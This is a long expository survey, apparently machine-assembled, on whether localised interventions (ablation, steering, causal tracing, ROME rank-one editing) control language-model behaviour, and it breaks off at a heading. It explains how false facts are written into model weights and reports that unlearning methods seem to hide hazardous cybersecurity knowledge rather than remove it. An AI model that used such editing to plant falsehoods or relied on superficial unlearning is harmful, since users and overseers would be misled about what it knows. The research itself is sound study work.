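# Whether localised interventions in neural networks reliably control behaviour

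## Interventions inside a network, and what it means for them to control behaviour

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and researchers can inspect and change every intermediate number. Interpretability is the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks. Its researchers often experiment with localised interventions, which are changes to a small part of a network's internal state or weights. They let the rest of the network run as usual and compare its output with that of the unaltered network. A control point is the neuron, set of neurons or direction where they intervene to change a behaviour.

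Yavuz recounts a recent example from the interpretability company Goodfire in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When a certain group of 18 neurons is removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. So the group matters to this answer, but claiming that it controls the answer requires more evidence, and claiming that it controls how the model reasons about such riddles requires much more. Removing only four of these neurons, or four quite different ones, might have had the same effect, and the effect might disappear if the riddle were reworded.

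### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers in the way most relevant to interventions, as a series of additions to a running vector h, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer contains two blocks, and each block reads h, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, a matrix converts h into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

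The first block in a layer consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head takes a weighted sum of the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, applies a linear map and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

The second block, the MLP or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are the neurons. Neuron i computes a single number from h, its activation aᵢ, and adds

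aᵢ · wᵢ

to the residual stream. The vector wᵢ is the neuron's write direction. Training fixes it, so on any given prompt only the amount varies. In the gated MLPs of many newer models the activation comes from a slightly more elaborate formula, but the second step is the same, as *Weight Patching* (2026) writes it out. Because everything in the stream adds up, a neuron also has a direct effect on each logit: leaving aside the final rescaling, it is aᵢ times the dot product of wᵢ with that token's column in the output matrix. The indirect effects, through later layers that read the changed stream, have no such tidy formula.

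A direction is any vector v in the same space as h, and the dot product h·v measures how far h points along it. Researchers often take a direction to represent a concept such as refusal or positive sentiment. Most of these directions combine the outputs of many neurons, but there is also reason to study single neurons. In a purely linear layer, one could rotate the hidden axes and rotate them back without changing the output, so no axis would be special. The nonlinear function inside the MLP breaks that symmetry because it acts on each hidden unit separately, and as Ferrando and colleagues explain, this makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that roughly 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

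### Three interventions

The simplest change is to scale a neuron. Multiplying its activation a by a factor c turns the stream into

h′ = h + (c − 1) · a · w

Setting c = 0 removes the neuron's contribution, which is called zero ablation, while a factor above 1 amplifies it. An experimenter can also replace the activation with another value a\*, giving h′ = h + (a\* − a) · w. This is called mean ablation if a\* is the neuron's average over a dataset. It is called resampling or activation patching if a\* is the neuron's value on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer replacements from other prompts because zero has no special role in the network, and setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

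Steering adds a vector to the stream:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the dose. The third intervention projects a direction out. For a v of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·v) v

after which h has no component along v at all.

These interventions have different effects even when v is a neuron's write direction. Scaling multiplies the neuron's existing activation, so a neuron with zero activation on a prompt stays at zero however large c is. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt. Projection removes everything earlier components wrote along v, whereas ablating one neuron removes only that neuron's contribution.

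Steering with a large αv also weakens everything else in the stream, because modern transformers rescale h to a standard size before each block reads it. If the added vector is three times as long as h and at right angles to it, the next block receives the original h at 1/√10 of its usual strength, or about a third. When α is large enough, too little of the prompt's information remains, and the output turns repetitive or incoherent. The value of α at which this happens has to be measured case by case.

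### Necessary and sufficient causes

A pattern of activations can correlate with a behaviour without controlling it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which rises from association to the effects of interventions to what would have happened in a particular case. A probe, a simple classifier that detects refusal from the activations, gives evidence of association. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses gives evidence of a causal effect, but it shows only that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, not that this is *the* refusal mechanism.

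Pearl also gave exact definitions for two senses in which one thing can cause another, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set them out. Let X be 1 if a component is active and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the behaviour occurs. Write Y₁ for the value Y would take if someone set X to 1, and Y₀ for its value with X set to 0. Then

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

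PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the behaviour would have been absent without the component, given that the component was active and the behaviour occurred. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the probability that activating the component would have produced the behaviour, given that the component was inactive and the behaviour was absent. PNS is the probability that the behaviour would occur if the component were active and would not occur if it were inactive. Neither PN nor PS determines the other, but they are linked through PNS, which equals PN times the share of cases where the component is active and the behaviour occurs (X = 1, Y = 1), plus PS times the share where the component is inactive and the behaviour is absent (X = 0, Y = 0).

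Suppose an experimenter switches a neuron on for a random half of the prompts and off for the rest, and the behaviour appears on 80% of the first half and 60% of the second. If switching the neuron on never suppresses the behaviour on any prompt, then PN = (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25 and PS = (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Without that assumption, PN could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, and PS anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Epidemiologists have to accept such bounds because they can't observe the same patient both exposed and unexposed. Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt with the neuron on and off, holding the randomness of sampling fixed, and count how often the behaviour changes. The count applies to those prompts and that intervention, and generalising from it takes a further argument.

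### Two neurons

A toy network has two neurons, A and B. Each adds one unit along the same direction when it fires, and the behaviour occurs once the total reaches a threshold.

| Units the behaviour needs | Silence A while B fires | Fire A while B is silent | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit remains, behaviour continues | 1 unit, behaviour appears | sufficient, not necessary |
| 2 | 1 unit remains, behaviour stops | 1 unit, nothing happens | necessary, not sufficient |

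The second column shows ablation and the third shows activation, and each kind of experiment tests only one of the two properties. An experimenter who only ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that neither neuron in the first network matters, and one who only activated them one at a time would conclude the same about the second. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this with OR and AND gates. They call the two experiments noising, which patches activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to see what breaks, and denoising, which patches activations from the normal prompt into the corrupted run to see what recovers. Backup heads in real transformers, which take over when the main heads fail, are an example of OR gates.

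Whether A is necessary or sufficient depends on the other neuron, B, and Pearl's probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) quantify this dependence. Say B fires on a fraction b of prompts, independently of A. In the one-unit network, PS for A is 1 and PN is 1 − b, because removing A matters only where B is silent. In the two-unit network, PN is 1 and PS is b. If b is 0.95, activating A in the two-unit network produces the behaviour 95% of the time, and a researcher who had never noticed B would report that A is both necessary and sufficient. That report would be right about the prompts tested but would fail on any set of prompts where B is usually silent.

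Denoising can also mislead when a component sits late in a circuit. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary. Yet denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, so it counts as sufficient, but only because its activation from the normal run already contains the results of the earlier steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, defines sufficiency more strictly, as the behaviour occurring when only the component is active, which patching experiments like this one rarely test.

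Real networks have thousands of neurons that contribute unequally, so necessity and sufficiency come in degrees. Yavuz measured this in three small models using two-step questions. One chain runs from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. For each chain, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the first-step question, whose answer is the intermediate name (here, "Simba"). The model then began its answer with that name in 9 of 11 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons the same way never changed the preferred answer.

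Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. The smallest subset that flipped the answer contained between one and eight neurons, depending on the chain. In 17 of the 28 chains that the full group could flip, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer alone, at least as measured by which answer had the higher logit. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 chains where the model's original preference was weak (under 4 logits) and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is tentative, but it is what the toy network would predict, because a weak preference is a low threshold that many different subsets can cross. Subset effects were also close to additive, with combinations achieving on average about 80% of the sum of their members' separate effects.

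### A formal definition with a threshold

If sufficiency is a matter of degree, a claim of sufficiency needs a cut-off and a stated set of prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, supply both. Their definition begins with a rule r, a list of neurons with a value for each. The intervention do(r) holds every listed neuron at its value while the model runs. For a prompt x, they take a neighbourhood of edited versions x′, made by deleting or replacing tokens. The precision of the rule is

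Prec(r, x) = P( f(x′ | do(r)) = f(x) )

that is, the probability that the model, run on an edited prompt with the neurons held fixed, still gives the output it gave on the original. The rule is a sufficient condition if this probability is at least τ. The aim is then to find the shortest rule that qualifies. Yu and colleagues search for it by adding neurons in order of their estimated contribution until precision reaches τ, and then dropping any the rule can spare. The search is a heuristic and may miss a shorter rule.

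With τ at 0.9 on Gemma-2-2B, the rules were very short, averaging 1.5 neurons for sentiment classification, with 92% precision, and 2.8 for completing factual statements, with 93% precision. The baseline, Circuit Tracer, ranks components by their estimated contribution to the output. Holding its top ten neurons fixed gave precisions of 31% and 50% on the same two tasks. So a component's large contribution to an output is a poor guide to whether holding it fixed will secure that output. Yu and colleagues also used four Chinese prompts to find a set of neurons, then held those neurons fixed while the model completed English text. The model produced Chinese in 89% of cases, compared with 60% when they used examples in the prompt to elicit it.

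This definition doesn't require a rule to be necessary for an output, so a network could contain dozens of equally short rules for the same one. The values at which the neurons are held also matter. Yu and colleagues held each neuron at 6.5 times the highest activation they had recorded for it, a multiple they chose because it worked best. They showed that one or two neurons can secure an output when driven far outside their usual range, but not whether those neurons secure it at the strengths they reach in ordinary use.

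### The quarrel in neuroscience

Biologists met these problems first. In 1978 the neurobiologists Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss were studying a giant nerve cell in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Other researchers had found that matching cells in related molluscs could set off behaviour, and some called them command neurons. In *Aplysia*, stimulating the cell never produced any behaviour; it only altered activity already under way. Kupfermann and Weiss recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990) that they felt their colleagues were using the term loosely. In *The command neuron concept* (1978), they proposed reserving it for a neuron both necessary and sufficient to start a given behaviour. To show that a neuron qualifies, a researcher has to record how it fires during the behaviour, remove it and see the response to the stimulus disappear, and then fire it *in its normal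 pattern* and see the complete behaviour. A neuron held at 6.5 times its maximum would not count, because that is not its normal pattern. Kupfermann and Weiss also allowed for a group of neurons that meets the criteria together when its individual members do not, which they called a command system.

Neuroscience's tests carry over readily to neural networks. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to judging interpretability claims, pairs ablation with lesions, which destroy tissue, and steering or patching with stimulation, which injects current. Lesioned brains can adapt to the damage, although the guide says they cannot. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) point out in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* that animals take days or weeks to recover from surgery, which gives other structures time to compensate, and that quick reversible silencing can reveal deficits that a lesion of the same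 structure does not. Ablation in a network resembles quick silencing, although later layers can make up for part of the loss within a single run.

The use of "necessary" and "sufficient" in biology is disputed. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argued that biologists misuse a phrase borrowed from formal logic. In logic, if P is sufficient for Q, then Q follows whenever P holds. Nature's editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) gives the example of the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*, which biologists often describe as necessary and sufficient for a retina, though the retina needs other genes as well. According to the editorial, some 3,500 papers a year use the phrase. The Yoshiharas argued that the strict wording had also done harm by excluding cells, since hardly any cell satisfies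 it. For example, the Mauthner cell, which drives the fast escape reflex of fish, failed to qualify as a command neuron. They proposed "indispensable and inducing" instead.

Others think the problem is not only one of wording. Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited…*, grants that nobody means a brain region could produce a mouse's cry without lungs. But she argues that complex behaviour depends on many conditions that are sufficient only jointly, and that experimenters almost never know all of them. A slightly different set-up changes the unknown conditions and may reverse the conclusion. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, adds that most such claims hold for averages over trials and individuals, and that being able to switch a behaviour on is different from explaining it. Krakauer and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience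 needs behavior*, point out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

Anderson and Sternberg defend the old usage of "necessary" and "sufficient". They say geneticists use the words as shorthand for the results of two experiments, and have never used them to define a gene. "Necessary" means that removing the gene stopped the process, and "sufficient" means that adding activity caused it in excess or where it would not normally occur. A gene can pass either test and fail the other, as one would expect given redundancy. In neuroscience, *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that several studies had found the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, unnecessary for retrieving memories, and that researchers who stopped there could have missed that activating it is sufficient. Anderson and Sternberg concede that when an experimenter silences a population of cells and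 later stimulates the same population, different cells within it may be responsible for the two results, so the conclusions apply to the population as a whole.

For neural networks the defence seems to me stronger than it is for brains, and

 the reason is access. An experimenter can rerun the identical input, hold everything else still and read every downstream activation, so the hidden conditions that worry Lindsay are at least open to measurement. Redundancy and dependence on context remain as troublesome as in animals. The two words are safe as labels for experimental results, provided that the prompts, the dose and the type of ablation go with them.

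### Four questions for a control point

The first step is to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, both or neither, which requires both removing the component and restoring it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that were not used to find the circuit.

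A dose-response curve, which plots the size of an effect against the strength of the intervention, can distinguish causes that ablation cannot. Anderson and Sternberg compare a car's petrol with its accelerator. Removing either stops the car, but pressing the accelerator harder makes it go faster, while a full tank makes it no faster than a half-full one. The curve also shows the range between the weakest intervention that works and the strength at which the output collapses. *The Neuroscience Lens* calls for at least five strengths in any steering experiment.

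The usual check for specificity is a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen neurons or directions of equal number, size or variance. This check is not sufficient, because Yavuz found a group of neurons that passes it but has little to do with the content of the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effect of the selected neurons also held on ten new questions. Yet giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions had no effect, and their activations barely varied from one question to the next. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and zeroing it removed no detectable information about any particular city.

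A stricter check is the double dissociation, which neuropsychologists use on patients with brain damage. Damage to brain region A impairs task X but not task Y, while damage to region B impairs Y but not X. Either result alone could mean that one task is more easily disrupted. When several circuits in a network are each tested on several tasks, damaging a specific circuit has a large effect on its own task and small effects on the others.

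The last question is whether the effect recurs on new prompts and datasets, in other models, and when other researchers test it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls steering fragile because its effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the architecture. A real effect can be narrow. In Yavuz's two-step experiments, the groups that turned "Scar" into "Simba" and its equivalents kept working when Yavuz reworded the same question, but their effect was much weaker on other chains of the same form.

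## Stored facts: where tracing and editing disagree

Facts are convenient for testing whether finding a location in a network gives control over a behaviour. A factual question has one right answer, researchers can check thousands of them automatically, and a change to one fact should leave similar facts unchanged. Between 2021 and 2023, three groups ran the first large test of this kind. The results did not support most people's assumption that knowing where a model stores a fact means knowing where to change it.

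### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express single facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value a. At each step they measured how fast p, the probability of "Dublin", was changing, and they added up the results:

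score = a · ∫₀¹ p′(αa) dα

This integral equals p(a) − p(0), the drop in probability from setting that neuron alone to zero. Dai and colleagues used several differently worded prompts for each fact and kept the neurons that scored high on most of them. That left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. The number is small partly because they adjusted the filter until the average fell between two and five.

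Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen only because they were very active, zeroing lowered it by 1.5% and doubling lowered it by 1.3%. The 29% drop follows in part from how the neurons were picked, since the score already measures the effect of zeroing. The size of the drop is more informative, because the model kept about 71% of its original probability without these neurons, so most of the support for the answer came from elsewhere.

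They also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding (its input vector) from the write direction of each selected neuron and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. To erase a whole relation, such as place of birth, they zeroed the write directions of 20 neurons. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 107% on places of birth and by 1% on other relations. Erasing work locations affected other relations more, raising perplexity by 141% on work locations and by 10% on the others.

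### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started from whole layers of GPT-style models. Their method, causal tracing, is a denoising experiment with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves every hidden state, meaning the residual stream at each token and layer.
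2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its clean value and lets the later layers compute as usual.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it brings back:

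IE = P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where a clean state rescues the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, above the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States just before the output also had large effects, as expected, but the effect in the middle layers was a new finding.

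A restored hidden state includes the contributions of all earlier layers, so Meng and colleagues also restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. They also restored hidden states while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which means that this effect had depended on the MLPs above them.

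From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, middle-layer MLPs retrieve what it has learned about that subject, and attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well.

### Rank-one editing

To test the proposal, they wrote new facts into a single layer using their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP's second matrix, W, turns the vector of neuron activations, k, into an output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that holds the subject's properties.

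To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor first averages the activations at the subject's last token over 50 texts with different random openings, which gives a key k\*. Next comes a search for an output vector v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" and barely changes how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The last step updates the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

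Here C records how keys vary together across Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. The edit can change the write direction of every neuron in the layer, and the change to the i-th neuron is Λ times the i-th entry of C⁻¹k\*. So ROME changes only one layer, but it spreads the change across that layer's neurons, and its specificity depends on the whole pattern of activations that identifies the subject.

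Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, and edited 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL one at a time. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model preferred the false answer to the true one, and the share of prompts about similar subjects on which it still preferred the true one.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, reworded prompt | True answer kept for similar subjects |
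|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons did little better here than making no edit. Dai and colleagues designed the method for a BERT model, so trying it on GPT-2 XL was more a test of transfer than an exact repetition, and the method did not transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the fact but also changed facts about similar subjects, and only ROME was both effective and specific.

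Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at every layer and token position. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at layer 18, close to the peak of the tracing map. The team took this match as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts.

### Edit success fact by fact

Tracing and editing results matched when averaged over facts. A layer can have high average tracing effects and high average edit success even if the facts that trace most strongly to it are no easier to edit there than any others. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the match also held for individual facts, using GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and 652 CounterFact facts that it completes correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the 4–9 range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit.

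For each fact and each of nine layers they computed two numbers. One was the tracing effect, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed:

(P_restored − P_noised) / (P_clean − P_noised)

In one of their examples the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised one, so a restoration that brought it back to 0.5 would score 0.54. They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and took the highest value over all tokens. The other number was the rewrite score, the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

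(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Tracing was a poor guide to editing. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit at that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 there and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer to edit with ROME alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

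These figures slightly overstate the case. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% may just reflect the difference between layer 28 and the other layers. But tracing added little even when the choice of layer explained much less of the variance. Hase and colleagues also edited with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tested other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Their conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, when they measured success on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they located facts by zeroing representations instead of restoring them.

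### Two readings of the mismatch

The disagreement may mean that tracing failed to find where the model stores facts. Noised embeddings are unlike normal input, and restoring five layers at once makes it harder to tell which layer matters. But zeroing representations, which doesn't involve noised embeddings, predicted edit success no better. Tracing also picked out the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens, though Hase and colleagues note that researchers have compared token positions only on average, not fact by fact.

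Hase and colleagues prefer a different reading, in which tracing locates the hidden states that carry a fact while the model runs, whereas editing requires a place where a change will outweigh whatever the rest of the network contributes. Suppose layers 16–20 together add 4 units to the logit for "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 units to the logit for "Paris". "Paris" then outscores "Seattle", even though the edit left the weights of layers 16–20 unchanged. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, so their result undermines choosing a layer by tracing more than it undermines Meng and colleagues' account of recall.

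If the second reading is right, tracing should become a good guide to editing when the two address nearly the same question. Hase and colleagues tested this with a task they called fact forcing, in which the editing method receives the same noised prompt that tracing uses and has to make the model produce the true answer. Tracing did become a better guide. With fine-tuning as the editing method, the tracing effect explained an extra 3% of the variance, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

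The difference between the two questions therefore explains only part of the mismatch. It may matter more that tracing restores a state the model computed itself, whereas editing searches for any change that makes the target answer likely, even if the layer would never produce such an output on its own. An editor with that much freedom can produce the new answer by changing nearly any layer, so the fact's original location hardly matters.

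The second reading still seems better, and it weakens a common argument. Researchers often intervene at the site their method identifies, see the behaviour change, and take this as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase and colleagues object that the experiment doesn't show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere. Comparing the result with edits to random neurons is too weak a test of this, because the relevant comparison is with a deliberate edit at another site. Their evidence comes from two models of at most 6 billion parameters and from short English prompts about simple relations.

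### Whether the weights hold knowledge

Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether researchers were locating and editing facts at all. According to the knowledge neuron thesis, MLP weights store facts, and changing those weights controls what the model states. Niu and colleagues called this an oversimplification at best. They found that the same editing methods could also change how a model handles certain grammatical patterns. In their view, the weights hold patterns of grammar and meaning that don't amount to knowledge.

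If an editing method works on grammar as well as on facts about capital cities, its success isn't evidence that the edited weights specifically store facts. Meng and colleagues had reported a limitation of ROME that supports the same doubt. Its edits work in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged. Altering both takes two edits, whereas a person who learned the first would know the second.

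However, there is some evidence that an edit can affect much more than one sentence. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote unprompted that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The edit therefore controlled what the model wrote about Curie in a range of wordings, but did not give it a consistent set of beliefs about him.

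### Many neurons per fact, many facts per neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied single neurons again, using newer models, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They examined both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the output. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how the model recalled it. This fits the result from Dai and colleagues, in which the correct answer kept 71% of its probability after they silenced about four neurons. In terms of the toy network with a threshold of one unit, each neuron contributes to the answer but hardly any are necessary.

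One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the model recalls John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't include "John".

Silencing this neuron could help an editor remove the password cracker fact, but it would also remove some of the support for the Gospel answer. Changing its write direction from "John" to "James", as Dai and colleagues did with other facts, would push both answers towards "James". Either fact might survive because other neurons support it too. The editor would then have to change more neurons, each of which may support other facts. Dai and colleagues also found shared neurons in BERT, but between facts with the same relation. Two such facts shared, on average, 1.23 of their roughly four neurons.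 They tried to limit the damage by editing only neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the relation's facts. That filter would not exclude the "John" neuron, because its two facts have different relations and share only the answer.

The sign of the activation also matters. When this neuron promotes "John", its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its write direction to the residual stream. Doubling the activation would strengthen "John", but clamping it at a large positive value, which seems the obvious way to switch a neuron on, should push the model away from "John".

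All of this can happen even if the neuron has one clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and "John" is a single concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one computational role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several. Most neurons also contributed little on any given input. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A neuron can therefore be important and have one clear role without being specific to any one fact. Singling out a fact takes a combination of neurons, such as ROME's key.

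### Choosing a place to intervene since then

Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, applied ROME at a software library's default layer and did no tracing of its own. This shortcut is reasonable given the results of Hase and colleagues.

Location may matter more for removing concepts. *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts, such as negation and deception, and looked for the layer where each separates most clearly from its opposite. Ablating a concept there suppressed it 3.59 times as strongly as ablating it at a layer just outside that region. But in 304 of 442 model-concept pairings, suppression was stronger at a later layer, where the concept's direction had stopped rotating. For negation in GPT-2 XL, ablation at the clearest layer left 59% of the original separation, while ablation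 one layer after that region left 31%. The later layer's advantage varied with architecture and reversed in Google's Gemma models, where it gave stronger suppression in only 44% of cases. These results don't contradict the findings on facts, because they concern broad concepts and the negation figures measure how separable the concept remains inside the network. They suggest that finding where a concept is clearest can narrow the search for the best layer to ablate without identifying it.

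Recent work on knowledge neurons has paid closer attention to side effects. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) scored sets of neurons on how much silencing them suppressed the target knowledge and how well it preserved other knowledge. An earlier method scored best on preserving other knowledge but suppressed its target less. Silencing neurons that do nothing would preserve all knowledge, so neither score means much without the other.

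Even strong suppression with few side effects may leave the knowledge in place. Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous material, and researchers usually judge them by how far the model's test scores fall. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that had been trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The same doubt applies to the relations that Dai and colleagues erased from BERT. A rise in perplexity shows that the model no longer produces the answers on those prompts, but only an attempt to recover the answers could show whether they were gone.

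## Bracket depth and parity: what removing one direction shows

After removing a direction from a network's activations, a researcher can easily check whether the information is gone by training a new probe on what is left. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran this check on networks that track a running state, such as the number of open brackets. The new probe read the state as accurately as the old one had. The removal had blocked one way of reading the state but left the state in place, so its effect on behaviour, large or small, could not show whether the network needed the state.

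### A test with a known answer

Jiang used three tasks in which a network reads a sequence and reports the current state at every position:

- In Parity, the sequence consists of 0s and 1s, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- In permutation composition, each token swaps or rotates three objects, and the state is which of the six possible arrangements has resulted.
- In the bracket task, Dyck-2, the state is the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

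Most of the networks had four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. They included a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer architecture that carries a running state forward instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose streams hold 768 numbers.

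In the usual test, the experimenter fits a linear probe that predicts the state from one layer's activations, projects the probe's direction out of that layer while the model runs, and measures how far task accuracy falls. Supposedly, a large fall means that the model depends on the state at that layer, and a fall near zero means that it does not.

On Parity and permutation composition, removing the probe's direction reduced the four-layer networks' accuracy above chance by between 0 and 4.9%. (The paper's appendix also gives drops of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity networks, which don't fit that range.) The networks need the state, because it is the answer they have to give, and in most of them the probe was reading the last layer, just before the output. The test gets this wrong, since losses of under 5% are usually taken to mean that the networks hardly use the state.

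### The refit check

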